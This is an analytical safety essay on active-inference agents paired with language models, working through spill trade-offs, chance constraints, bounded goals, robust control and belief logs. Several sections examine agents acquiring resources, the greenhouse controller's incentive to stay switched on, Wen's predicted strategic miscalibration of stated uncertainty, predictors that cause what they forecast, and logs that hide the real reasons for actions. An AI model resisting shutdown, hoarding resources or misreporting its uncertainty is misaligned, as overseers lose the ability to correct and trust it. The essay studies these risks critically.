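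A bigger problem is that Wen's scores, evenly spaced from 0.2 to 0.8, do not follow from the formula in the pseudocode, which is the information-gain form of G. The formula needs logarithms, but the alignment column holds numbers between 0 and 1, so the natural fix is to treat them as probabilities and take their logs. For careful titration, that gives −0.9 − ln 0.95, or −0.85. The recalculated scores put the plans in the same order as Wen's. But for the formula to produce Wen's original scores, careful titration would have to fit the preferences worst of the four plans, and adding base at once would have to fit them best.

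The formula doesn't use the risk column either. A likely spill can affect the choice only by lowering the alignment figure, which the language model supplies in a design like this.

Asking a person scores lower than using the probe because Wen rates its information gain at 0.5, against 0.9 for the probe. Asking would score higher if its rating were above about 0.95. Wen derives neither the 0.5 nor the 0.9, so whether the assistant acts alone or asks first depends on two guesses. An assistant that is already 94 per cent sure the solution is acidic has only 0.23 units of uncertainty left on that question. Most of the probe's 0.9 must therefore come from learning how acidic the solution is, and Wen gives no probabilities for that. A colleague could read the same probe and might also know that somebody had filled the bottle with the wrong buffer, so asking could provide more information than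 the probe alone.

The preference weights do not form a valid preference distribution, which needs mutually exclusive outcomes with probabilities that sum to one. The weights add up to 4.25, and the preferences overlap, since an assay can be late, wasteful and badly logged all at once. The weights could instead be separate yes-or-no preferences, with 0.95 for no spill and 0.05 for a spill. The penalty is then ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for a spill and ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for a delay, so the assistant would accept a spill risk of up to 59 per cent to avoid a certain delay. It would accept a risk of up to 37 per cent to ensure a proper log. Whoever gave the rule about corrosive reagents a weight of 0.95 presumably did not intend these trade-offs.

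### A proper spill calculation

A cleaner version of the problem has three outcomes: the assay is done safely and on time, it is done safely but late, or there is a spill. The assistant can work fast or carefully. In this version, both plans yield the same information about the hidden states, so they differ only in expected log preference. The numbers are invented.

| | Done safely | Late but safe | Spill | Score |
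|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference distribution C | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.001 | |
| Careful plan | 0.70 | 0.2999 | 0.0001 | 0.77 |
| Fast plan, as the assistant predicts it | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.22 |
| Fast plan, if 10% of attempts really spill | 0.851 | 0.049 | 0.100 | 0.89 |

The assistant works fast because the fast plan scores 0.22 and the alternative scores 0.77, and it picks the plan with the lower score. If the real spill risk is 10 per cent, the fast plan should score 0.89 and be rejected. The assistant still chooses it because it calculates the score from its own predictions rather than the real risk.

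Even with perfect predictions, the assistant would choose the fast plan until its spill risk reached about 8 per cent, although C gives a spill a probability of only 0.001. To make the assistant reject a 1 per cent risk, a designer would have to lower that probability to about 10<sup>−24</sup>. It has to be so small because the score uses logarithms, so making a spill a thousand times less preferred adds only 6.9 to its penalty.

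The same thing shows up more simply when the alternative is a certain delay. The largest spill risk the agent will accept to avoid it is

$$p^* = \frac{\ln(C_{\text{done}}/C_{\text{late}})}{\ln(C_{\text{done}}/C_{\text{spill}})}$$

With a spill preference of 0.001, this comes to 32 per cent. With 10<sup>−24</sup> it is still 4 per cent. Both preferences are explicit in C, but probably few people could look at either one and guess the behaviour it leads to.

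The answer also depends on what counts as information. In the earlier off-switch example, the controller observed the outcome directly, and such an agent gets credit for learning it. If the agent here did the same, the careful plan would get some of that credit, because whether it will finish on time is uncertain. The limit of 8 per cent would fall to about 5 per cent, and a spill preference of roughly 3 × 10<sup>−9</sup> would be enough to rule out the 1 per cent risk. The designer has to get this modelling choice right as well as C.

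### Three faults that look alike from outside

Suppose the assistant works fast and spills the base. One possible cause is that it predicted the risk correctly, but a wrong trade-off in C made that risk acceptable. The fix in that case is to change C, which is easier when preferences are explicit because an engineer can find the number and recalculate.

Another possible cause is a wrong prediction, as in the table. Changing C is then nearly useless. If the assistant still predicts that the fast plan spills once in a thousand attempts, it will work fast even with a spill preference of 10<sup>−24</sup>. Changing C alone would correct its behaviour only at a preference of about 10<sup>−267</sup>. The error is in B, or in the language model that supplied the estimate. Separate experiments test how reliable such estimates are.

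*Prior preferences in active inference agents* describes a less obvious prediction fault. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri trained agents to cross a grid of nine squares, where only 6 of the 256 possible plans reached the goal. Agents with a single fixed preference distribution came to rate some failing plans above successful ones. They had seldom tried the failing plans, so their predictions about them were vague. Expected free energy made these unfamiliar plans look safe because a vague prediction is closer to a sharply peaked preference than a confident prediction of the wrong outcome is.

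The laboratory assistant could make the same mistake if it scores plans by the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes. If it knows nothing about a plan, it gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third, and the divergence is 2.01. A plan that is certain to finish late but safely has a divergence of 2.31, so the assistant would choose a one-in-three chance of a spill over a certain delay.

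Torresan and colleagues found that their agents mostly reached the goal anyway, partly because they chose each move by combining many plans. Softer preferences reduced the problem, and some agents eventually learned where the bad plans led by trying them. Learning this way is harmless in a small grid, but an agent handling corrosive reagents would cause an accident by trying a bad plan.

The remaining fault is an omitted outcome. Wen's assistant prefers that no reagent touch "bench or researcher", but its detector responds only to liquid on the bench. If reagent splashed on somebody's hand, the detector would miss it and the assistant would record a success. Its preferences also leave out fumes, and the needs of a colleague who was going to use the same bottle of base. Like the burst pipe that the greenhouse's designer never thought of, these outcomes have no score, so their probability is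 counted as part of "done safely", and adjusting the existing numbers can't fix that.

### Does writing "no spills" into C take less foresight than a penalty?

Wen uses the assistant to show what is wrong with designing rewards. An agent rewarded for finishing quickly might pour in concentrated base and splash it. Engineers could add penalties for spills and overheating, but Wen objects that they would have to anticipate "every possible failure mode". With active inference, "avoid spilling corrosive reagents" is instead an intrinsic preference in C.

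But somebody had to think of spills in order to write that sentence. Calling the preference intrinsic changes where it sits in the program and does nothing to reduce the foresight it takes. Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function in reinforcement learning", and that designers generally have to do it in advance. In the spill example the translation is easy: a penalty of 6.8 for a spill, relative to finishing safely, expresses the same preference as the 0.90 and 0.001 in C. (How far this equivalence extends is a matter for formal results.)

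In *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) applied the translation to simulated cars on a crowded road. They attached "gatekeepers" to cars. Each gatekeeper regularly simulated 128 possible futures, scored them against a preference distribution, and switched its car between an aggressive and a defensive driving style. The paper states that stakeholders "need only specify their preferences over system outcomes". To specify those preferences, the researchers combined a reward for speed, a reward for defensive driving and a penalty for collisions, chose the constants by judgement, and converted the total into probabilities. Because the cars could observe everything, the researchers also dropped the information terms, which left ordinary expected utility.

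Over 1,200 simulated runs, cars controlled by gatekeepers crashed less than cars that always drove aggressively. When all twelve cars under study had gatekeepers, crashes stayed close to the level of purely defensive driving for the first half of a run, then rose above it. To reduce collisions, Walters and colleagues recommend changing the preference distribution or increasing the collision penalty. That is sensible, and a reward designer would do the same. The experiment involved no language model, and the gatekeepers had access to the road's true state when simulating it, so it provides little evidence about what happens when predictions are wrong.

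Wen could reply with better arguments than the word "intrinsic". Probabilities must sum to one, so a designer can assign almost all of C to familiar good outcomes and leave very little for "anything else". An accident that nobody imagined then counts as bad by default, whereas a list of penalties doesn't penalize it. A reward designer can get the same advantage by rewarding only familiar good outcomes. The method also works only if the agent can predict "anything else". An assistant with no concept of fumes will predict "done safely" even while fumes fill the room.

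The best reply, in my view of the dispute's merits aside, is the one that the language model makes possible.

A sentence such as "do not hurt anyone" covers fumes, splashes and much else without listing them, and a model with enough common sense could recognise each case as it came up. A table of numbers cannot do this. But the benefit comes from the language model rather than active inference, since a reward designer could have a language model grade outcomes against the same sentence. The model would also still have to foresee the fumes while planning, because recognising them afterwards is too late.

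### Limiting the probability of a spill

If an agent will trade safety for speed, its designers can limit or forbid the trade. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026), which concerns agents whose goals gain and lose priority over time, suggests giving any safety goal a minimum weight and removing prohibited behaviours from the agent's repertoire. A minimum weight keeps safety from disappearing, but a large enough gain in speed can still outweigh it. A ban on adding base before measuring the pH allows no trade. It works even if the assistant's spill estimate is wrong, because it doesn't use the estimate, but someone has to know which actions to ban.

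A rule against any chance of a spill would stop the assistant from handling liquids at all. van de Laar, Şenöz and colleagues (2021), in *Chance-Constrained Active Inference*, set a limit on the probability instead. The designer defines a safe region $S$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, and the agent's belief about each future state must satisfy

$$\int_S q(x)\,dx \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

If the agent's prediction already meets the condition, the method leaves it unchanged. If too much probability lies outside the safe region, the method scales that probability down to exactly the tolerance $\epsilon$ and scales up the rest so that the total remains 1. With a tolerance of 1 per cent and a prediction that is 90 per cent safe, it multiplies the safe part by 1.1 and the unsafe part by 0.1. The agent then looks for actions that would make the corrected belief true.

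The published example tests a safety constraint on a simulated drone that must stay above a height of 1 in a gusty vertical wind, with a 1 per cent tolerance for violations. A second drone has an ordinary goal instead, a bell-shaped preference centred on a height of 2 with 1 per cent of its probability below the safe height. Over 10,000 runs, the constrained drone mostly kept its violations under 1 per cent, while the second drone consistently exceeded that. This is because, under the published settings, the wind scatters the drone slightly more widely than the preference allows for. A drone aiming at 2 should therefore fall below 1 about 1.3 per cent of the time, even though its preference gives that outcome a probability of only 1 per cent.

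The drone with the ordinary goal also pushed itself back down whenever it rose above 2, because it was matching a distribution. The constrained drone made no correction when it was high enough. An operator would probably prefer the constrained drone's behaviour for both safety and cost.

In the laboratory, a 1 per cent limit on the probability of a spill serves the purpose of the 10<sup>−24</sup> spill preference, and a safety officer could understand it. It is by far the best answer to a wrong trade-off. The limit has to cover the right period, because an assistant that runs 100 assays at 1 per cent each has a 63 per cent chance of at least one spill. It also treats a drop and a litre alike. Robotics researchers sometimes limit the average over the worst cases instead, which takes severity into account. *DiffCVaR* (2026), on steering robots around moving obstacles, notes that meeting such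 a limit implies meeting the probability limit too.

None of this corrects a wrong prediction. Van de Laar and colleagues gave their drone the true wind statistics. If the real variance of the wind were twice the value in the drone's model, a drone hovering where it predicted a 1 per cent chance of a violation would be in violation 5 per cent of the time. Likewise, the assistant that predicts a 0.1 per cent spill risk passes a 1 per cent limit whatever the real risk is. The method also leaves out the information-gain term, though van de Laar and colleagues note that others have shown how to add one. A designer who wants the assistant to measure before it pours would need to restore that term.

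### Learning the preferences

If designers can't foresee everything that matters, perhaps the agent can learn it. The evidence for C has to come from people, because the agent could learn the wrong preferences by counting what happens, as it does for the other tables. Suppose the designer's C carries the weight of 1,000 imaginary observations, one of them a spill, and the assistant then spills in 10 of its first 100 assays. Counting would raise the spill's probability in C from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, and the assistant would penalise spills less because it had caused so many.

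Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, built an assistant that infers a user's goals through conversation. A language model proposes goals the user might have, written as sentences, and the system compares them in pairs to work out which are more likely. It can add goals as the conversation continues, since someone shopping for cake ingredients may not mention until asked that the cake must be dairy-free. The assistant doesn't use active inference, but a hybrid agent could use the same method to fill in its preferences, and a person could read the result.

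One of their tests, which used 30 multiple-choice questions in place of real users, separates the trade-off problem from the omission problem. When the right answer was certain to be among 20 candidates, the pairwise method ranked it first every time, while asking a model for the most likely candidate succeeded about 60 per cent of the time. When the system had to generate the candidates itself, the pairwise method's accuracy fell to 33 per cent, no better than the simpler methods. Thirty questions are not many, and a system has chances to recover in conversation that it lacks in a quiz. Still, one would expect this drop if good inference over a list cannot make up for missing candidates.

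Even when an agent learns what people want, somebody may still have to set how much those wants count. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), agents model what others want and weight it by an "empathy parameter". If that parameter were low, an assistant that knew exactly how much the researcher minded spills could still work fast and risk them.

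### Asking when unsure

Wen's assistant could ask a person questions, but it could not learn much about its own preferences that way. It has uncertain beliefs about the pH, the temperature, the enzyme and the safety equipment, but not about what the researcher wants, so an answer can only give it information about chemistry.

Suppose the designer adds a hidden state for whether the researcher would rather lose the sample than risk a spill, and the assistant considers both answers equally likely. A reliable answer then provides another 0.69 units of information. This lowers the score for asking from −0.39 to −1.09, which is better than the careful plan's −0.85. Asking would still score better if the assistant gave the less likely answer a probability of only 17 per cent. A pH probe cannot supply this information, so the assistant would have a reason to ask even with better instruments.

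As with the off switch, this reason disappears once the assistant is confident. Keeping it permanently unsure is no solution, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful to people, and that its usefulness falls more steeply when it has more actions to choose from. They also point out that the robot in their model can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. If there are other sources, the robot may have reason to disable its off switch, learn what the human wants from those sources, and then decide for itself.

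When there is nobody to ask, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) recommends keeping people's options open instead of committing to an objective that may be mistaken. Measuring the pH rules nothing out, while a burn or a discarded sample cannot be undone, so this rule favours Wen's careful plan even if C omits spills. It may be the most promising of the replies to omitted outcomes, because the designer has to recognise irreversible changes in general rather than each possible accident. The rule still relies on the assistant's predictions, though, so an assistant that predicts base never splashes will not treat pouring it as a threat to anyone's options.

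## Formal results on whether the agent's goals are bounded

A mistake in C would do less damage if the agent stopped once it had enough. Proponents claim that an active inference agent stops because it tries to match a preference distribution, and a match can be complete. A reward maximiser continues as long as more reward is available. "Enough" can mean a quantity, such as a thousand paperclips, or a level of reliability, such as keeping the soil moist nine days out of ten, and the mathematics differs.

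### Matching and maximising

Reliability is the easier case to calculate. Suppose C gives 0.8 to the first of two outcomes and 0.2 to the second, and the agent can see directly which one has happened. There is then no ambiguity, so expected free energy (G) is just the divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts and those it prefers. For a fully observed world, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, write this divergence as an expected surprise minus an entropy:

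$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid\pi)}\big[-\ln p_C(s)\big] - H\big[q(s\mid\pi)\big]$$

The expected surprise is the expected log preference with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Plan | Expected surprise | Entropy | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome 80% of the time, second 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| First outcome every time | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |

The agent gets the best possible score when the distribution of outcomes matches its preferred distribution. Making the first outcome more common than that worsens the score, even if the change takes no resources. This stopping point comes entirely from the entropy term. Without that term, the score would depend only on expected surprise, and making the first outcome more common would improve it. The agent would then be an ordinary maximiser of expected utility and would produce the first outcome whenever it could.

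When the agent observes everything, the entropy is also its information gain, so the same term makes the agent seek information and eventually stop. Designers sometimes drop this term to simplify the calculation, as they did for the gatekeepers for simulated cars, but this also removes the stopping point.

The stopping point also depends on how sharp the preferences are. Da Costa and colleagues turn a reward R into preferences by making C proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where β sets how strongly the agent favours rewarding states. If the first outcome is worth 1 and the second 0, preferences of 0.8 and 0.2 correspond to a β of about 1.39. Doubling β raises the first preference to 0.94, and doubling it again raises it to 0.996, at which point the agent behaves almost exactly like a maximiser. The preferences in Prakki's hybrid research assistant are much sharper. Its C puts "detailed information"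 56 natural-log units above "basic information", which leaves basic information with a probability of about 5 × 10<sup>−25</sup>, so the assistant has a stopping point in theory but would never be seen to stop there in practice.

The argument for bounded goals works better for quantities. An agent rewarded for each paperclip always has a reason to make another. A preference distribution over an unlimited range of totals cannot express that goal. Its probabilities must sum to one, so they shrink towards zero as the total grows, and the agent eventually regards more paperclips as worse.

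Unlike an unlimited reward, a preference distribution (C) that peaks at a finite amount discourages the agent from exceeding that amount, but this protection is easy to lose. Most implementations use a finite list of outcomes. If the last item is "a million or more" and has the highest preference, nothing discourages the agent from making a billion. The peak of C could also be absurdly high, such as a trillion. A reward designer can get the same protection by capping the reward.

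### Two results that link active inference to reward

In the same paper, Da Costa and colleagues prove that the stopping point disappears in the limit as β grows without bound, where any plan that minimises G also maximises expected reward. The proof assumes a finite number of states, a finite planning horizon, and an agent that already knows the reward and how its actions change the world. If the agent can't see the state directly, its inferences about the state must also be exact.

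A standard active inference agent is guaranteed to choose the best action for reward only when it plans one step ahead. With longer plans, it weights each first action by summing $e^{-G}$ over every sequence that starts with that action, including sequences it would abandon after seeing the results of its earlier actions. For example, a first action with three mediocre continuations (G = 1 each) gets a weight of 1.10, so it beats one with a perfect continuation (G = 0) and two hopeless ones, which gets about 1.

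A newer version, called sophisticated inference, assumes that the agent will choose well at each later step and plans backwards from the final step. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this version maximises reward over any finite horizon, again in the limit of infinitely sharp preferences. So a standard agent may collect less reward than a maximiser, but only because it plans badly, which is not a reliable safety feature.

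One difference remains even in the limit: when several plans earn the same reward, active inference picks the one that leaves the future state least predictable. For example, if two states are equally rewarding, a plan equally likely to end in either scores 0, while a plan that always ends in the same one scores 0.69, and the lower score is preferred. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as keeping options open. That description is a little generous, because entropy measures how unpredictable the future is regardless of who decides it, so a coin tossed by somebody else has as much entropy as a free choice between two equally likely options.

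The 2024 paper on agency, in which Da Costa and colleagues rewrite reinforcement learning agents as active inference agents, goes in the other direction. It makes three assumptions:

- The agent and its environment evolve together as a random process.
- The agent responds deterministically to a sufficiently detailed description of its environment.
- The possible histories are countable, meaning that one could number them in a list.

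None of these limits what the agent pursues. The derivation defines the agent's "preferences" as the distribution over what will happen given its history, averaged over the agent's choices. An agent that will hoard steel forever therefore counts as preferring a future full of hoarded steel, and it gets what it prefers. If every agent matches its preferences in this sense, matching them cannot make an agent's goals bounded.

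The two frameworks can also produce very similar behaviour. In the paper's maze, small reward changes made a maximiser as cautious as an active inference agent: a one-dollar charge for standing in the middle, and a penalty of $1,001 instead of $1,000 in the bad arm. Whether an agent's goals are bounded depends on the shape of its preferences, which the designer chooses in either framework.

### Why a goal that can be met still favours resources and survival

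An agent with a modest target may still need resources to reach and maintain it. Suppose each reserve tank of water divides the greenhouse controller's daily risk of dry soil by ten. The controller observes the soil directly, and the table gives its score for one day under two invented preference distributions.

| Reserve tanks | Chance of moist soil | G if C gives "moist" 0.99 | G if C gives "moist" 0.999999 |
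|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.144 | 1.056 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.009 | 0.0004 |

With the first C, the best plan is to buy one tank and stop. With the second, the score keeps improving until there are five tanks. Both goals are bounded, but reaching the second bound takes a lot of equipment. Neither C mentions tanks, so an inspector who read only the preferences would not learn that the controller had a reason to collect them.

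The controller similarly has a reason to stay switched on, because it has to meet its goal again every day. Under the first C, a day of certain drought carries a penalty of 4.6. If switching the controller off would leave the soil dry, staying on avoids a penalty of 4.6 for a controller that plans one day ahead and 46 for one that plans ten days ahead. The controller has no such reason if it expects a gardener to take over and do the job equally well. It is therefore safer to define C by the state of the soil, which somebody else could maintain, than by the controller's own success at watering.

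In the framework paper, Wen predicts that hybrids will develop drives of this kind. Wen expects "Instrumental Convergence" under evolutionary pressure, with agents saving frequently used observations, budgeting their tokens and forming coalitions to share knowledge. Wen also predicts self-preservation, with agents possibly protecting their position through "strategic uncertainty calibration" and cautious updates, and building reputations that help them bargain for resources. In Wen's example, an agent admits to a 12 per cent error in its model of colours but recommends changing it gradually to preserve its 92 per cent accuracy on shapes.

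That example may be reasonable, but an agent that adjusts its stated uncertainty for strategic reasons is no longer reporting it honestly, which would undermine another of the four claims. Competition also makes it harder to say when an agent has enough reputation. An agent may need only a fixed amount of computing time to do its job, but if it has to outbid its rivals for that time, the reputation it needs depends on theirs.

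Wen proposes two safeguards. Agents must write down their instrumental goals in ordinary language, as extensions of their core preferences, and people can audit each agent's history of minimising variational free energy. The first safeguard would help if agents complied, but the tank example shows that an agent can pursue a resource without any written statement of that goal. A person would have to examine the agent's plans as well as its preferences.

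The second safeguard measures the wrong thing, because an agent can have low variational free energy simply because its tasks are easy. Free energy can't fall below the surprise of the observations, so even a perfect model of a fair coin averages 0.69 nats per toss, while a decent model of a coin that always lands heads gets close to zero. Since Wen's higher-level agents may favour subcontractors with low scores, an agent could gain resources by avoiding difficult tasks.

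Wen suggests testing how agents respond to human feedback in the middle of a task, how far their preferences drift from the original constraints, and whether obsolete agents that face replacement adopt survival strategies. These tests would provide much better evidence than the mathematics can, because Wen's predictions concern a population of language models under selection, which no theorem about expected free energy covers.

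### Control in a maze

Wilson and colleagues measure an agent's control over its surroundings by its empowerment, which is the most information that its choice of action could carry about its next observation. If every action leads to the same observation, empowerment is 0 bits. If the agent can reliably bring about two different observations, it is 1 bit, and with three it is log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.585 bits.

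Their maze has cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, placed at random, and a cue that shows which arm has the cheese. The agent can go left, go right or visit the cue. It cannot leave an arm after entering it, so it gets the same observation from then on, whatever it does.

At the start the agent has 1 bit of control because it has two distinct options, visiting the cue or entering an arm. The left and right arms count as one option because, as far as the agent knows, each is equally likely to hold cheese or a shock. After the agent visits the cue, its three actions have three distinct results, and control rises to 1.585 bits. Control falls to 0 once the agent enters either arm. Wilson and colleagues set the agent's beliefs by hand, so these values can be calculated from the layout of the maze.

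The simulation shows how an agent with a simple goal can gain control by looking for information, even though nobody gave it a preference for control. The agent then gives up all that control when it walks into the arm with the cheese, which is mildly encouraging because it means control was only a means to an end. But the cheese never runs out and nobody can take it away, so the agent has no reason to keep any control in reserve. The greenhouse controller does have a reason to, because it has to succeed again every day.

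Wilson and colleagues conclude from these three values that people must govern more capable agents through the agents' preferences. They argue that agents with no empowerment respond only to physical constraints, agents with intermediate empowerment respond to direct controls and to changes in their preferences, and highly empowered agents require "internalist governance", which works through the agent's model and preferences.

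The maze does not test this because it contains no overseer and no attempt to control the agent from outside or by changing its preferences. A locked door would stop the agent whether or not it had seen the cue. Locking one arm after the agent has visited the cue would leave it two distinguishable results and bring its empowerment back to 1 bit, so by this measure an external constraint works by reducing the agent's control.

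The measure is also sensitive to choices that have little to do with governance. In the standard software version of the maze, the agent's observation combines its position, its reward and the cue, which makes 24 possible observations. Each action leads to different observations, so empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything. Wilson and colleagues built a simpler maze for this reason. They also note that if the measure counts only the actions the agent would actually take, an agent that likes cheese always has zero empowerment, because it always visits the cue and then the cheese. A regulator who used that version of the measure would put a competent agent in the group that needs only physical constraints.

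The conclusion rests on the sensible idea that an agent that understands a building can find a way round a locked door. But a more capable agent with the wrong preferences can also do more harm, so increasing capability seems to me a poor reason to rely less on external limits.

 

A fair test would give the agent a barrier it could learn to get around, then compare that barrier with a change to C as the agent learned more.

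### Predictors that can affect what they predict

All the agents discussed so far have preferences that somebody gave them. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue that a language model could come to behave as if it had goals just because developers train it to predict. In active inference, an agent can close the gap between its predictions and its observations by changing its beliefs or by changing the world. Training a language model changes its beliefs. However, the model's outputs also change the world, because people publish them, carry out the plans in them, pick up ideas from them and pass them to other software. Some of the consequences end up in the text that developers use to train later models.

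In 2023, Kulveit and colleagues thought that the main thing language models lacked was a fast connection between their actions and their later training. They described three ways to create one, from loosest to tightest: training a new model on text that an older one had published, fine-tuning a model on its conversations with users, or updating it continuously from its own outputs and users' responses. They expected that commercial pressure would push developers in this direction and that models would then learn to make the world fit their predictions.

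A predictor could lower its expected error by influencing the outcome it forecasts. Suppose a model forecasts whether a shop will run out of flour, and customers react to the forecast, so that publishing a probability of q makes the real chance of a shortage 0.1 + 0.8q. A forecast of 0.5 is then exactly right, and its expected error (the average of −ln of the probability it gave to what happened) is 0.69. A forecast of 0.96 is too high, because the real chance is only 0.87, but its expected error is 0.46. A predictor that took its own influence into account would therefore do better by publishing 0.96 and causing customers to buy up the flour.

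The main question is whether training would ever produce such a predictor. Ordinary training fits a model to text that already exists and doesn't reward it for having made that text easier to predict. The incentive arises only if something links the model's earlier outputs to lower error later. Kulveit and colleagues partly acknowledge this, since they require feedback from deployment into training and enough similarity between successive models for one to identify with the next. They report no experiment, so they identify a risk to look for but don't establish that current models have the drive.

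One way to avoid the problem is to build a disinterested predictor, which has nothing to gain from any particular outcome. In the flour example, it would estimate the chance of a shortage if nobody saw the forecast. Its developers would score it only on cases where nobody had seen the forecast, so it would gain nothing by causing a shortage. However, the estimate would become inaccurate if a shopkeeper published it.

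A complete hybrid can't be disinterested, because C ranks some outcomes above others. In the numerical design, the language model itself could still be disinterested, provided that it only supplies estimates and developers don't train it on the results of the agent's actions. The all-language design doesn't allow this separation, because the same model makes the predictions and pursues the preferences.

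### A guarantee for wrong predictions

An agent with sensible, bounded goals can still cause an accident if its model of the world is wrong. Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making*, offer the best formal reply to this problem. Their agent, DR-FREE, does not trust its learned model completely. It considers every model within a certain distance of the learned one, finds the worst case, and favours actions that keep the worst case as good as possible. For a single step, leaving out the cost of the action itself, it solves

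$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{p\,:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,\bar p]\,\le\,\eta}\ \Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,q] + \mathbb{E}_{p}[c]\Big)$$

Here $\bar p$ is the learned model of how actions change the world, and $p$ is any alternative within the radius η. The distribution $q$ can encode the goal, and $c$ is a cost, such as a penalty for being near an obstacle. Shafiei and colleagues show that finding the worst of the infinitely many alternatives reduces to a single-variable problem that a computer can solve easily.

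The researchers tested DR-FREE on small wheeled robots that had to reach a destination without hitting obstacles. They deliberately biased the position data used to learn the robots' model. DR-FREE reached the destination every time in simulation and worked on a real robot. An agent that minimised free energy without allowing for errors crashed unless the shortest path was clear.

In a second test, with a simulated four-legged robot, DR-FREE never reached a state that the simulator counts as a failure. The version without the safeguard did so in 6 per cent of episodes, but with only 30 episodes that is about two failures, so the difference could easily be luck. The comparison with two other methods is more convincing, because they failed in 20 and 23 per cent of episodes.

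The guarantee covers errors in the predicted effects of actions, as long as the real probabilities lie within the radius. If the laboratory assistant predicts a 0.1 per cent risk of a spill and the real risk is 10 per cent, the radius must be at least 0.37. A radius of 0.01 would cover real risks only up to about 0.8 per cent. If the learned model gives a probability of zero to an outcome that can happen, the divergence is infinite and no radius is large enough, so the method can't protect against an outcome that the designer left out.

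The guarantee also doesn't cover a mistaken goal. Shafiei and colleagues list errors in the agent's cost or reward as a problem for future work. *Learning-Based Robust Control* (Jesawada, Russo and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed a version that learns the rewards as well as the effects of actions, but an agent can learn the wrong reward.

Choosing a very large radius is not safe either. When Shafiei and colleagues increased it by 50 per cent, the robot drove into an obstacle. Its uncertainty about its own model outweighed everything else, including the penalty for a collision, so it headed for the destination, where it was least uncertain. They write that the robot may accept physical risk to avoid the risk that its model is wrong. The designer has to supply the radius, and Shafiei and colleagues suggest that future agents should learn it.

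Making an agent robust to model errors can also lead it to acquire more resources. In the greenhouse, the controller whose C gives "moist" 0.99 had no reason to buy a second tank. If it allows for model errors within a radius of 0.02, it does have a reason, because the second tank lowers the worst-case score from 0.020 to 0.010. A third tank does not improve the worst case, so the goal is still bounded, but the controller now seeks two tanks instead of one.

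### Language models and target levels

Reinforcement learning agents, like active inference agents, can be given bounded goals, such as keeping a resource near a target level. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), a reinforcement learning agent learns to keep two internal resources near set points of 1 and 2. It gets the first under control before the second, and both then stay close to their targets however long the simulation runs.

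In an all-language hybrid, however, a language model has to recognise when it has reached the target and act accordingly. Pihlakas (2025) tested language models on simple tasks that require this kind of restraint over many steps. In one, the model had to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it. In others, it had to keep one or more quantities near a target, where too much was as bad as too little. It also had to balance several goals that had no upper limit.

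The models often behaved as if they understood the task, but occasionally, after a period of sensible behaviour, a model would start to increase a single quantity continually while neglecting the rest, and it usually did not recover. Both the step at which this began and the quantity involved varied between runs, so an average over many runs could look balanced even though individual runs were not. Anyone who repeats the tests on newer models should therefore examine each run separately.

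Pihlakas tested language models without an active inference agent around them. A numerical hybrid should be less prone to this failure, because an ordinary program compares the predicted level with C at every step. An all-language hybrid has no such program, and a sentence in C that sets a target would not help if the language model stopped following it halfway through a long task.

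## Experiments on whether a language model's stated beliefs explain its actions

A readable belief helps people oversee an agent only if it drives what the agent does. Suppose an all-language greenhouse controller writes "the soil is probably dry" and then waits. The belief may well be true, but anyone relying on it would have expected the controller to water the plants. The problem is harder to notice if the controller writes a sensible belief and then takes a sensible action for an unrelated reason. People could read its log for months without seeing anything wrong, then fail to predict an important action. This objection applies most directly to the claim that the agent's beliefs can be inspected, but it also applies to written preferences.

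### What a log of beliefs leaves out

A language model can influence an agent in ways the log doesn't show, even before the agent has a belief to record. For example, a gardener's note might say that a plant's leaves are drooping and that somebody watered it an hour ago. A language model that turns notes into simple readings might pass on "drooping" and leave out the watering. The log would then show a correct belief update based on an incomplete reading, and a reader would notice the omission only by checking the original note.

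If the language model supplies likelihoods, the log records them but not the reasons for them. Suppose the controller starts with a 0.5 probability that the soil is dry, and the model swaps its two estimates, giving the note a probability of 0.1 if the soil is dry and 0.9 if it is moist. The controller's later calculations are all correct, but its probability of dry soil drops to 0.1. Waiting now scores 0.326 and watering 0.337, so the result doesn't favor watering, even though the plant needs it.

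The language model can also leave out plans. If the model in Wen's laboratory example had proposed only two, adding base at once or starting again, the assistant would have added the base, and the log would have recorded that it chose the better of the two.

When the language model also does the scoring, it may choose a plan first and then produce scores that fit it. Readers could easily miss this, just as they could miss that Wen's published scores, which look plausible, do not follow from the formula.

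The experiments below tested language models alone, without an active inference agent. They are mostly relevant to all-language hybrids, where the language model does everything, and to the parts of a numerical hybrid that the language model handles.

### A key, a door and a wall

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far a model's actions depart from its own beliefs. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, move around a nine-by-nine text grid to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, but none of its earlier moves. They recorded 200 attempts containing 3,194 decisions. For comparison, they also made the model choose before it had done any reasoning.

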